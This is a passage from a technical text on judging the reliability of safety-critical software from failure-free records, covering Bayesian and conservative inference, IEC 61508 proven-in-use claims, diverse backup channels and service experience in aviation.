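When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has only a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. A system would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for a billion more. An observer would first need to see 810 million failure-free hours to be 90 per cent sure that the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would get through its 90 million hours without a failure.

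This calculation gives the same limits as before. Under the revised weights, the probability that λ is greater than 3/t₀ is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so an observer who accepts the equal weighting can say that the rate is below 3/t₀ with 95 per cent probability. Without a prior, 95 per cent confidence describes how rarely an inadequate system would pass the test, not the probability that the rate is below 3/t₀.

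Littlewood and Strigini concede that the equal weighting is unrealistic. It puts as much weight on rates between one and two failures an hour as on all rates below one. A natural alternative is to give equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, but after a record without failures this leaves infinite weight on rates close to zero and produces no usable prediction. Engineers with good reasons to expect a low rate can start from a prior that favours low rates, but much of their conclusion then depends on those reasons.

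### Conditions on the record

Some developers look up the required number of hours of failure-free operation and declare their software good enough. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) argues that this generally won't work, because the developers' records don't meet the conditions on which the calculation depends.

This calculation applies only if the software stays the same. If a manufacturer updates it every two years, the fleet of 10,000 aircraft can collect at most 80 million hours on each version. That many failure-free hours would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Hours flown with the A320's L103+ software were not evidence about the vulnerability introduced in L104. In a mailing-list post, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, Ladkin (2015) complained about developers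 who presented such numbers to assessors even though their software had been through many versions.

Past and future use must also match. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode, which lets technicians examine its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The developer knows the combination, but a customer may not, and the operating records probably don't include it.

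Suppose such software has run for 100 million hours without a failure, and a customer installs it where the combination occurs once every 10,000 hours. The record supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but the actual rate in the new installation is 10⁻⁴, more than 3,000 times higher. The two uses might be the same in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require future inputs to have a distribution identical to that of past inputs, not just a similar one.

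Engineers may not even know all of a system's inputs. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) recounts an experiment in the North Sea in which a team jammed the satellite navigation signals around a ship, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but the team then asked the makers of its components and found that one small part relied on GPS for timing. Years of failure-free operation with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

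The figure of 3/λ hours holds only if people notice and record every failure. If they record only one in ten, the clean record has to be ten times as long, about 30/λ hours. On an aircraft, a monitor or backup may correct a wrong output before the crew sees any effect. Ladkin and Littlewood require the records to include these failures too.

Finally, the calculation treats operation as a series of trials, like tosses of the same coin, in which earlier results do not change the chance of failure. Mathematicians call this a Bernoulli process, or a Poisson process when time is continuous. A device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency can fit the model well. In Ladkin's example, it clears its memory after each shutdown command, so it starts every emergency in the same state.

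Testing can also be enough to show that such devices meet their targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. One test rig could run them in 160 days at five minutes each.

Software that keeps information from one operation to the next is harder to assess because its chance of failure can change, as it did with the counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units. Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating everything between one restart and the next as a single trial. This works if the restarts are frequent and clear the memory. The 2022 paper *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* argues that a Bayesian assessment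 does not need to assume that tests are independent.

### The dispute over "proven in use"

These conditions matter most in industries that accept a clean record in place of a prescribed development process. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories and other plants, allows this for components that are "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. Users need records of hours in use, a way to tell safe failures from dangerous ones, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable with the old.

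The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The IEC, which publishes the standard, also issued a technical specification (IEC, 2016) that provides for proven-in-use claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. However, Annex D in part 7 of the standard lists the failure-free hours needed for all four levels.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical claim based on such figures. A customer wants to run a SIL 3 safety function on an operating system with about 100 million hours of recorded operation without failure. SIL 3 permits between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. By their figures, 30 million hours would show a rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95 per cent confidence. Annex D uses the stricter end of the range and requires 300 million hours, so the customer's 100 million would not be enough.

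Ladkin and Littlewood's main objection applies whichever figure is right. An operating system receives such a long sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown that the same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice, and they see no plausible way to show that future sequences will have the same distribution as past ones. Yet Annex D calls its approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, as Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

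Other engineers reject the method itself, some because they object to giving software a failure rate at all. They argue that a program is either correct or incorrect and does not wear out. Littlewood (2015) answered one of these critics, Nick Tudor, in a mailing-list exchange. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* argues that the main uncertainty comes from the software's interaction with the outside world. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, even if the program always responds to that input in the same way.

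In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue against the assumption that the chance of failure stays constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through that day without failing. Daniels and Tudor also describe a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next. They accept that the assumption might be warranted for a simple safety interlock with no memory, but consider it unwarranted in most cases.

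In a 2022 paper replying to them, Ladkin argues that their examples break the rules of the method and so cannot show that it is flawed. The date is an input to the leap-year program, and the record contains no future dates, so it justifies no confidence about what will happen on them. The counter keeps its value from one run to the next, so those runs are not independent trials.

Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but his answer depends on knowing that the program uses the date. An engineer who didn't know this would see four years of failure-free operation and have no reason to distrust the calculation. Not knowing about the input also keeps the fault undiscovered. The method is therefore safest for small, well-understood systems. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Ladkin agrees that engineers can't just take a number from Annex D and apply it to their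 software.

He has a stronger argument for keeping some form of the claim. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The design predates the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so the company would nominally have to rewrite the software before the sensors could be used in a new safety-critical application. The rewrite would have almost no service record, while the program it replaced had a long one. This is a good reason to count service experience as evidence, even if the company cannot turn it into a precise failure rate.

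In a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin reported that almost everyone agreed Annex D was not enough, but that they disagreed a lot about what to add. The IEC has since revised the annex for a third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

### Millions of simulated tests

Cheap computing has made large numbers of tests practical for some software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran a control algorithm already in service. On ordinary hardware, each processor core completed 320 tests a second, including an automatic check of every answer. Without the checks, a core could run about a million tests a second.

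At 320 tests a second, one processor core needs four hours to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests that show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a program fails no more than once in a million demands on average. If a program is very small, testers can try every input instead of relying on statistics. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in under four hours.

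Even a rough limit on a program's failure rate can help engineers decide what to improve. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and the backup has a rate of 10⁻². If the analyst gives the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, only part C seems to matter. But if the evidence supports no better than 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup together have a failure rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, ten times that of part C, so engineers should work on the pair first.

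Simulation also weakens the argument that testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take too long. At ten inputs a second, three billion hours contain about 10¹⁴ inputs. If a flight-control algorithm were as simple as Ashmore's and responded to each input separately, 10,000 cores could test that many in about a year. Real flight controls also respond to what happened earlier, so engineers would have to simulate whole flights, including how the aircraft moves after each command. Ashmore thought even 4.6 million hours of testing was barely plausible for real-time software.

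More computing power does not remove the other doubts. The simulated hardware may behave differently from the real computer. If the automatic checker uses the same wrong requirement as the program, it will approve every dangerous answer that follows from that requirement.

The simulation also has to represent very rare situations realistically. Suppose a program always fails in a situation that occurs once in ten million flight hours. Its true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. If the simulator never produces that situation, the program could complete three billion simulated hours without failing. To simulate the false spikes behind the Qantas 72 upset at a realistic frequency, engineers would have needed to know about a sensor-unit failure that had not yet happened.

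## Combining prior evidence with a clean record

Engineers usually have some idea how reliable a system is before it enters service. For an airliner, they have reviewed its requirements, tested its software and perhaps proved some of its properties. Giving every failure rate equal weight ignores this evidence. Bayesian statistics can use it, but a complete prior needs a weight for every possible failure rate, and engineers cannot tell from reviewing a program whether 10⁻⁷ per hour deserves twice the weight of 10⁻⁸.

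In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

### One belief and its worst case

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s shows the need for such a method. Its main protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands to shut down the reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met this target. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that finding. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident that the software met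 the original target could treat it as certain to meet the weaker one.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examined this kind of argument. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and will say nothing more. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 99 per cent of the weight on exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 1 per cent on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

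0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is ten times too high to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The expert would have to be about 99.9 per cent confident to support that claim. A short clean record helps a great deal, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to a newly certified aircraft type. If the claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the true figure is no worse than 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong, a passenger on an early flight faces a risk of up to

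0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

Tightening the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. Strigini (2025) uses a more pessimistic illustration, in which a tenth of new types have an accident probability of 10⁻² per flight, giving an overall risk of about 10⁻³. The inputs to these illustrations are not measurements.

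### The chance of another clean period

For some systems, an assessor may reasonably believe there is no dangerous fault. The probability of perfection, p, is the assessor's degree of belief that a system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) showed how to combine p with a clean record without requiring the assessor to state any other belief.

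Suppose the system has run for T hours without failing, and the question is whether it will run for another T. If it is perfect, it will. If it has a fault that causes failures at rate λ, it had a chance of e^(−λT) of surviving the first T hours and e^(−2λT) of surviving both periods. By Bayes' theorem,

chance of another T clean hours = [p + (1 − p)e^(−2λT)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)e^(−λT)]

The assessor doesn't know λ. With p = 0.9 and a clean record of a million hours, the answer changes with λ like this:

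| Failure rate if there is a fault | Chance of another million clean hours |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.1% |
| 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 97.4% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9995% |

A very rare fault would probably stay hidden for another million hours, and a frequent one would almost certainly have appeared already. The worst rate lies in between. To find it, write x for e^(−λT) and set the derivative of the formula with respect to x to zero. This gives x = √p ÷ (1 + √p), and the chance of another clean period at that point is

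worst-case chance = 2√p ÷ (1 + √p)

For p = 0.9 this is 97.4 per cent, and for p = 0.5 it is 82.8 per cent.

Spreading the doubt over several rates can only raise the chance of survival. The formula would then have the average of x² on the top and the average of x on the bottom, and the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x. The same inequality appears in Eckhardt and Lee's model of program versions.

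An observer who gave every failure rate equal weight would put the chance at 50 per cent. That figure also depends on an assumption, the equal weighting, because the worst-case formula gives zero at p = 0. Without any prior belief, a clean record of any length is compatible with a fault about to appear.

The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being estimated. With the λ that minimises the chance of another clean period, the probability of perfection rises from 0.9 to about 0.95 after T clean hours. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against quoting such a figure as conservative. If the fault caused failures so rarely that T hours were unlikely to reveal it, the record would hardly raise the probability of perfection above 0.9.

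### Priors that only look pessimistic

Combining p with equal weighting of every failure probability between 0 and 1 gives an optimistic prediction after a clean record, even though it implies that a faulty system will fail on half of all demands on average. A system that bad would fail almost immediately, so a few successes make the observer nearly certain that there is no fault. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 clean demands, the calculated chance of another 1,000 is 99.95 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent in the worst case.

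*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for assessors who can state more than one belief. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and says how likely each range is. Each prior that agrees with those statements defines a separate inference problem. The solution finds the worst answer among them by putting all of each range's probability at a single point, usually one end of the range. Researchers had previously solved such problems case by case.

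Their example shows how much depends on the shape of a prior. If every possible failure probability gets equal weight, 4,602 clean demands give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will succeed, a 90 per cent chance for the next 500 and an 82 per cent chance for the next 1,000. If the assessor accepts only the total weight that this prior gives to each of three ranges, and not how it is spread within them, the same claims require between about 39,000 and 52,000 clean demands, depending on the claim and on where the ranges begin and end. The roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about the spread within each range, which the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

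### Predictions for a whole service life

The probability that a system is perfect matters more in predictions over longer periods. If that probability is p, the chance of surviving any period is at least p, because a perfect system never fails. A system with a known positive failure rate will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough.

| Future operation ÷ clean record | Equal weighting | Worst case, p = 0.5 | Worst case, p = 0.9 |
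|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 51.6% | 90.5% |

One million clean hours give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have an average of 270 failures in the 90 million hours it will fly over its life, so the bound doesn't help in judging whether there will be any. An assessor who can defend p = 0.9 can say that there is at least a 90 per cent chance of no failures.

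Strigini and Povyakalo note that 90 per cent confidence that a system has no catastrophic fault would arguably meet the regulators' verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is "not anticipated" to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type. But they doubt that anyone would accept this alone. If the remaining 10 per cent could include a system that fails on one flight in a hundred, people would also want evidence that the system would fail rarely even if it had a fault. That evidence can be much weaker than a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, and operation without failures adds to it.

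The same method gives a worst-case average for the failure rate in the next hour. With p = 0.9 it is about 0.039 ÷ T, which reaches 10⁻⁹ after 39 million clean hours. The fleet of 10,000 aircraft would fly that in about a year. With equal weighting the average is 1 ÷ T, and the fleet would need 25 years. But the p = 0.9 average at 39 million hours combines a 96 per cent chance that there is no fault with a 4 per cent chance of one with a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, far above the catastrophic limit.

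### Extending operation in steps

If past operation can justify only a limited period of future operation, a manufacturer can start with a few units and add more as the clean record grows. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how fast it can expand. The confidence horizon is their term for the amount of future operation that the record supports at a chosen level of confidence. The table shows some of the values of p that this horizon requires.

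| Horizon ÷ clean record | p for 90% confidence | p for 95% | p for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If p = 0.92, two clean months with a fleet of fixed size are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the next ten will also be clean. p can be well below the required confidence if the next period of operation is short, but it must be almost as high if the period is very long, because the record then adds little.

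A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory delivers aircraft at a steady rate, the total hours flown rise with the square of the time, t, since deliveries began. For a horizon of five times the record, the total must reach six times its present value, so

(t + further time)² = 6t², and further time = (√6 − 1)t ≈ 1.45t

One clean year then justifies about 17 more months of operation, compared with five more years for a fleet of fixed size. The delivery rate doesn't matter as long as it stays constant.

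A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In a hypothetical case, an operator runs five self-driving vehicles on a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. The pilot supports 600 further vehicle-months, which would last the original five vehicles ten years, but the growing fleet uses them up in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month in the first year of expansion, the horizon is about 15 months. Managers can therefore choose a rate of expansion that leaves them time to notice a problem and act on it.

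With no record, the horizon is zero unless p alone is high enough, so the first hours have to come from rigs, simulators or test flights, where a failure would harm fewer people. The total risk over successive steps is limited. At the outset, an assessor with p = 0.9 puts the chance of a failure ever occurring at no more than 10 per cent, however many steps follow.

A single failure from a design fault reduces the probability of perfection to zero. If the assessor has stated no other beliefs about the system, the worst-case chance of surviving the next period also drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, since operators normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product until someone has found the fault. A repaired product needs a new prior. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can keep some confidence after a failure, but only if they had already stated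 further beliefs about how bad the system could be if it has a fault.

Assessors could justify a high p for few complex systems. Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming instead that the failure rate is probably below some tiny value. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would add at most 1 percentage point to the probability of failure over the next 10 million hours, so the assessor can treat it as zero. Over the fleet's 90 million hours, the same rate would add nearly 9 percentage points, so the approximation works only for limited periods.

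### A complex channel backed by a simple one

A small backup is a better candidate for perfection than the system it protects. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a complex channel A, which probably has faults, and a channel B simple enough that it may have none. In a nuclear plant, A might analyse hundreds of measurements, while B shuts down the reactor if the pressure is too high. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and

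chance that both fail ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million.

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities would be wrong, because demands that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. But B either has a fault or it doesn't, whatever the demand, so a hard demand cannot affect whether B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the formula assumes the worst case, in which B fails every time A does.

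Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extended the result to systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, by using A's failure rate instead. If a complex channel fails once in a million hours and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system would, on paper, meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

Nobody knows exactly how often A fails or how likely B is to be imperfect, and the two uncertainties may be connected. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the project went well, in which case A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If it went badly, A fails once in 100 demands and B has a 50 per cent chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average figures for A and B gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying within each case and then taking the weighted average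 gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times as much.

One solution is to set aside a probability, C, for a shared mistake that defeats both channels, such as a misread requirement. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, takes C as 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that British nuclear practice allows anyone to claim for common causes. With 10⁻³ for each channel, the total is

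10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Making A ten times more reliable would reduce this only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Shared mistakes account for nearly all the risk, and C is as hard to measure as the beta factor.

Burns and Littlewood argue that the doubts can be independent for one kind of failure, a program missing its deadline. Engineers would measure A's running times and calculate B's from a model of the code and processor, so a mistake in one method need not affect the other. Burns and Littlewood assume that the deadlines themselves are right.

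The basic argument also assumes that B can always bring the system to a safe state. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a backup that acts at the wrong moment can cause an accident. The generator control units on the Boeing 787, for example, would have cut off the power as a precaution. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to include such unwanted actions in a type of monitored system proposed for aircraft.

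### Doubts about the tests

All these calculations also assume that past successes were independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao asked what happens if an assessor is almost, but not completely, sure of this. Their example is a nuclear protection system that should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that successes tend to follow successes, and a 5 per cent chance of the opposite tendency.

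As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the system meets its target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. In the extreme case of dependence, where every test has the same result as the one before, a system that misses the target could still have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests. If the results were independent, a system with even a tiny failure probability would eventually fail, so a long enough clean record makes dependence the more likely explanation. In practice, the results might be dependent because the tests are all too easy, or because the program that checks the answers is missing failures.

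The possibility of perfection prevents the fall. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor of a nuclear protection system starts with 70 per cent confidence that it has no faults. Further clean tests then never reduce confidence, but it levels off below certainty. If the assessor gives a 5 per cent chance to successes following successes, the ceiling is about

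0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93 per cent

By that point, only two explanations for the clean record are left: the system is perfect, or the tests would have passed even if it had faults. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish between the two. Engineers would learn more by planting known faults to see whether the tests catch them.

### Where the probability of perfection comes from

Conservative inference makes worst-case assumptions about everything except the beliefs the assessor states. If the evidence supports p = 0.5 but the assessor states 0.9, the calculated risk of failure in the next period is 2.6 per cent instead of 17.2 per cent.

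The size of a program gives a rough check on whether a p of 0.9 is plausible. Under the earlier formula for independent faults, e^(−m), p is 0.9 only if the expected number of dangerous faults is about 0.1. The estimate based on German's figures left four faults with safety implications in a million lines of code, and at that density the program could be no longer than about 26,000 lines. For the full million lines, p would be about 0.02 and the worst-case chance of another clean period would be only 25 per cent. Not all of those faults could cause a catastrophe, so p for a particular failure may be higher. Even so, a p of 0.9 is much more believable for a small interlock than for a complete flight-control system.

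Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for p. One is an estimate of how many faults a program had before verification and what share of them verification catches. The other is a series of similar products from the same organisation that proved fault-free. To be 95 per cent confident that a process produces perfect software at least nine times in ten, an assessor would need 29 perfect products in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Few makers of critical systems have that many comparable products, and even those could not be sure that all 29 were perfect, because long service without failure shows only that any remaining fault rarely causes one.

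Formal proof can raise p, but the proof tool may be unsound or the specification wrong. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, built models that combine proof, testing and evidence about the development process, and found that some gave very conservative results. The value of p must also allow for wrong requirements, such as the altimeter rule in the thrust reverser example.

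Expert judgment is a poor substitute for data here. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that weather forecasters learn to give accurate probabilities because they soon find out whether it rained. An assessor of critical software sees few products and may never learn which were perfect. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether the confidence that standards provide leads to sound predictions. Counting faults or failures would not answer this question, because software of this quality is not expected to show any. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly.

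Until such data exist, a regulator can work backwards from the confidence it requires. To be 99 per cent confident that a system will run without a dangerous failure for another period as long as its clean record, the regulator needs a p of 0.96, which means that no more than one comparable system in 25 has a dangerous fault. If two of the 20 such systems it has already approved turned out to have dangerous faults, the manufacturer should have to explain why the new system is different.

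## Evidence carried over from earlier designs

Airliners crash less often than any test programme could have shown before they entered service. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and had three fatal accidents, not counting the crash of Air India flight 171, whose cause was still undetermined. Including that crash, the rate was about 5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. To show such a rate in advance with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 60 million test hours without a crash. All the world's commercial jets together took about nine months to fly that many hours in 2025.

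One year is a small sample when accidents are this rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its average for 2021 to 2025 is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012 to 2016.

### Downer's explanation

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, calls this the aviation paradox. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he argues that tests and calculations cannot establish such low rates, because engineers never know whether a test reproduces everything that matters in service. For example, to find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists still argue about which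 birds to use, how many and at what speed.

The difficulty grows with the reliability target. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines", in which each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate circumstances ten times as rare.

Yet regulators' predictions for new airliners have mostly held up. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that this is because the predictions really come from the service history of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, investigate failures at great expense and build the lessons into the next type. Boeing collects such lessons in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when planning new jets. Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials both promised large savings in weight, but manufacturers waited to adopt them in airliners until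 military aircraft had used them for decades.

The inference has five steps:

1. An earlier type has flown long enough to reveal how often it fails.
2. Investigators have traced its failures, and the manufacturer has corrected the causes.
3. The new type keeps most of the old design, and airlines will use it in much the same way.
4. Tests and analysis show that the changes do not make failures more likely.
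5. The new type should therefore fail about as often as the old one, or less.

Step 4 is the weak point. Suppose the old type flew 100 million hours without a particular failure, which supports an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The new type has one redesigned part, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the redesign introduced a fault that causes this failure once in 100,000 hours. That possibility adds an average of 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than three times the limit from the old record. The old type's hours are no evidence about the new part, so engineers have to rely on the same kinds of test and analysis that Downer distrusts, although they have much less to test.

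Downer also draws too strong a conclusion from the accident record. He infers that the critical systems of airliners go more than a billion hours between failures on average. Showing that for a single system would take three billion hours without a failure, and all commercial jets together have flown only about two billion hours since 1959, in dozens of different types. The record does support a claim about the overall rate of accidents caused by systems, because the 2025 accident rate, even with every cause included, was about half the 10⁻⁷ per hour that British regulators allowed for such accidents. If an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, their average rate is probably below 10⁻⁹ per hour, but a few could be far above it.

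### What counts as similar enough

Nobody has a general measure of how similar two designs must be for evidence about one to apply to the other. They have to match in whatever could cause the failure, but engineers may not know what that is. The tail of the Dan-Air 707 looked like a stronger version of one that Boeing had already tested, but a steel plate had changed how the loads reached the fasteners. The failure data for the 787's battery came from industrial cells with a similar design but a different working life.

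The manufacturer has to stay similar too, because a long service record is evidence about aircraft that workers assembled properly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Downer regards this as different from the failures that usually bring down modern jets, because it involved no obscure property of the design.

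Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but Downer doubts that they could ever define "light modification" completely. His own theory has the same difficulty separating small changes from radical ones. He treats composite airframes as a cautious step because military aircraft had them first, though he acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers called them a radical innovation. If analysts decide only afterwards which designs were radical, they can use slow change to explain any safety record.

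### Ten successes in ten projects

Sometimes only the company and its methods carry over to the new system, rather than an earlier design. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record can justify. Suppose a company has used the same method on n projects, and every product has met its reliability target. Suppose also that each project has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that the observer initially gives equal weight to every value of p between 0 and 1.

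After n successes, the weight on each value of p is proportional to pⁿ. Averaging p over those weights gives

expected chance of success next time = ∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For n = 10 the answer is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, so after ten successes out of ten the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successes in a row. Boeing's accident statistics list 32 jet models or families that have flown commercially in the past five years. Even if all of them had come from one company and met every target, the formula would give only 33/34, or 97 per cent.

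An observer who already trusted the method would get a higher figure, but Littlewood and Strigini found little data to justify that trust. They consider even the formula optimistic, because it assumes that the next project is similar to the previous ones. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system. The company, the programming language and the tools might all be the same, but engineers have no accepted way to calculate how much the remaining differences should reduce confidence. Even an update of a working program can introduce a vulnerability, as the A320's L104 did.

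Littlewood and Strigini also examined improvement in small steps, which is close to what Downer describes. A manufacturer replaces the weakest part of a product, keeps the new version in service long enough to build a convincing record, and then repeats. This can work if the parts affect one another in simple, well-understood ways. Otherwise, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. In large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

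A good record can also end abruptly. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in a recent software update caused a large outage.

### Similarity in the rules

Under the FAA's guidance on rule 25.1309, manufacturers can use similarity to an earlier design in place of some analysis. For a major failure condition, a review of the design and installation plus a good service history is usually enough. The history can come from a similar design if its functions and the effects of its failure are the same. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis. The FAA may accept engineering judgment without a calculation if the system is simple and conventional. It may also do so for a complex system if the manufacturer can rigorously show that the system matches an earlier one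 in every relevant respect, including its installation, though engineers still have to decide which respects are relevant.

A separate US rule, section 21.101, covers changes to certified aircraft. The manufacturer must normally meet the safety standards in force when it applies to make the change. It may keep to older standards if the change is not "significant", if the area in question is not affected by the change, or if the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. The rule lets manufacturers keep well-proven designs, but it can also preserve features that would not meet current standards on a new aircraft. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a derivative of a 1960s design.

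### Two engines over an ocean

The clearest numerical use of service experience is in approving twin-engine aircraft for long flights over water. If one engine stops, the aircraft must reach an airport using the other. From 1953, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at their single-engine speed. The FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under a scheme called ETOPS.

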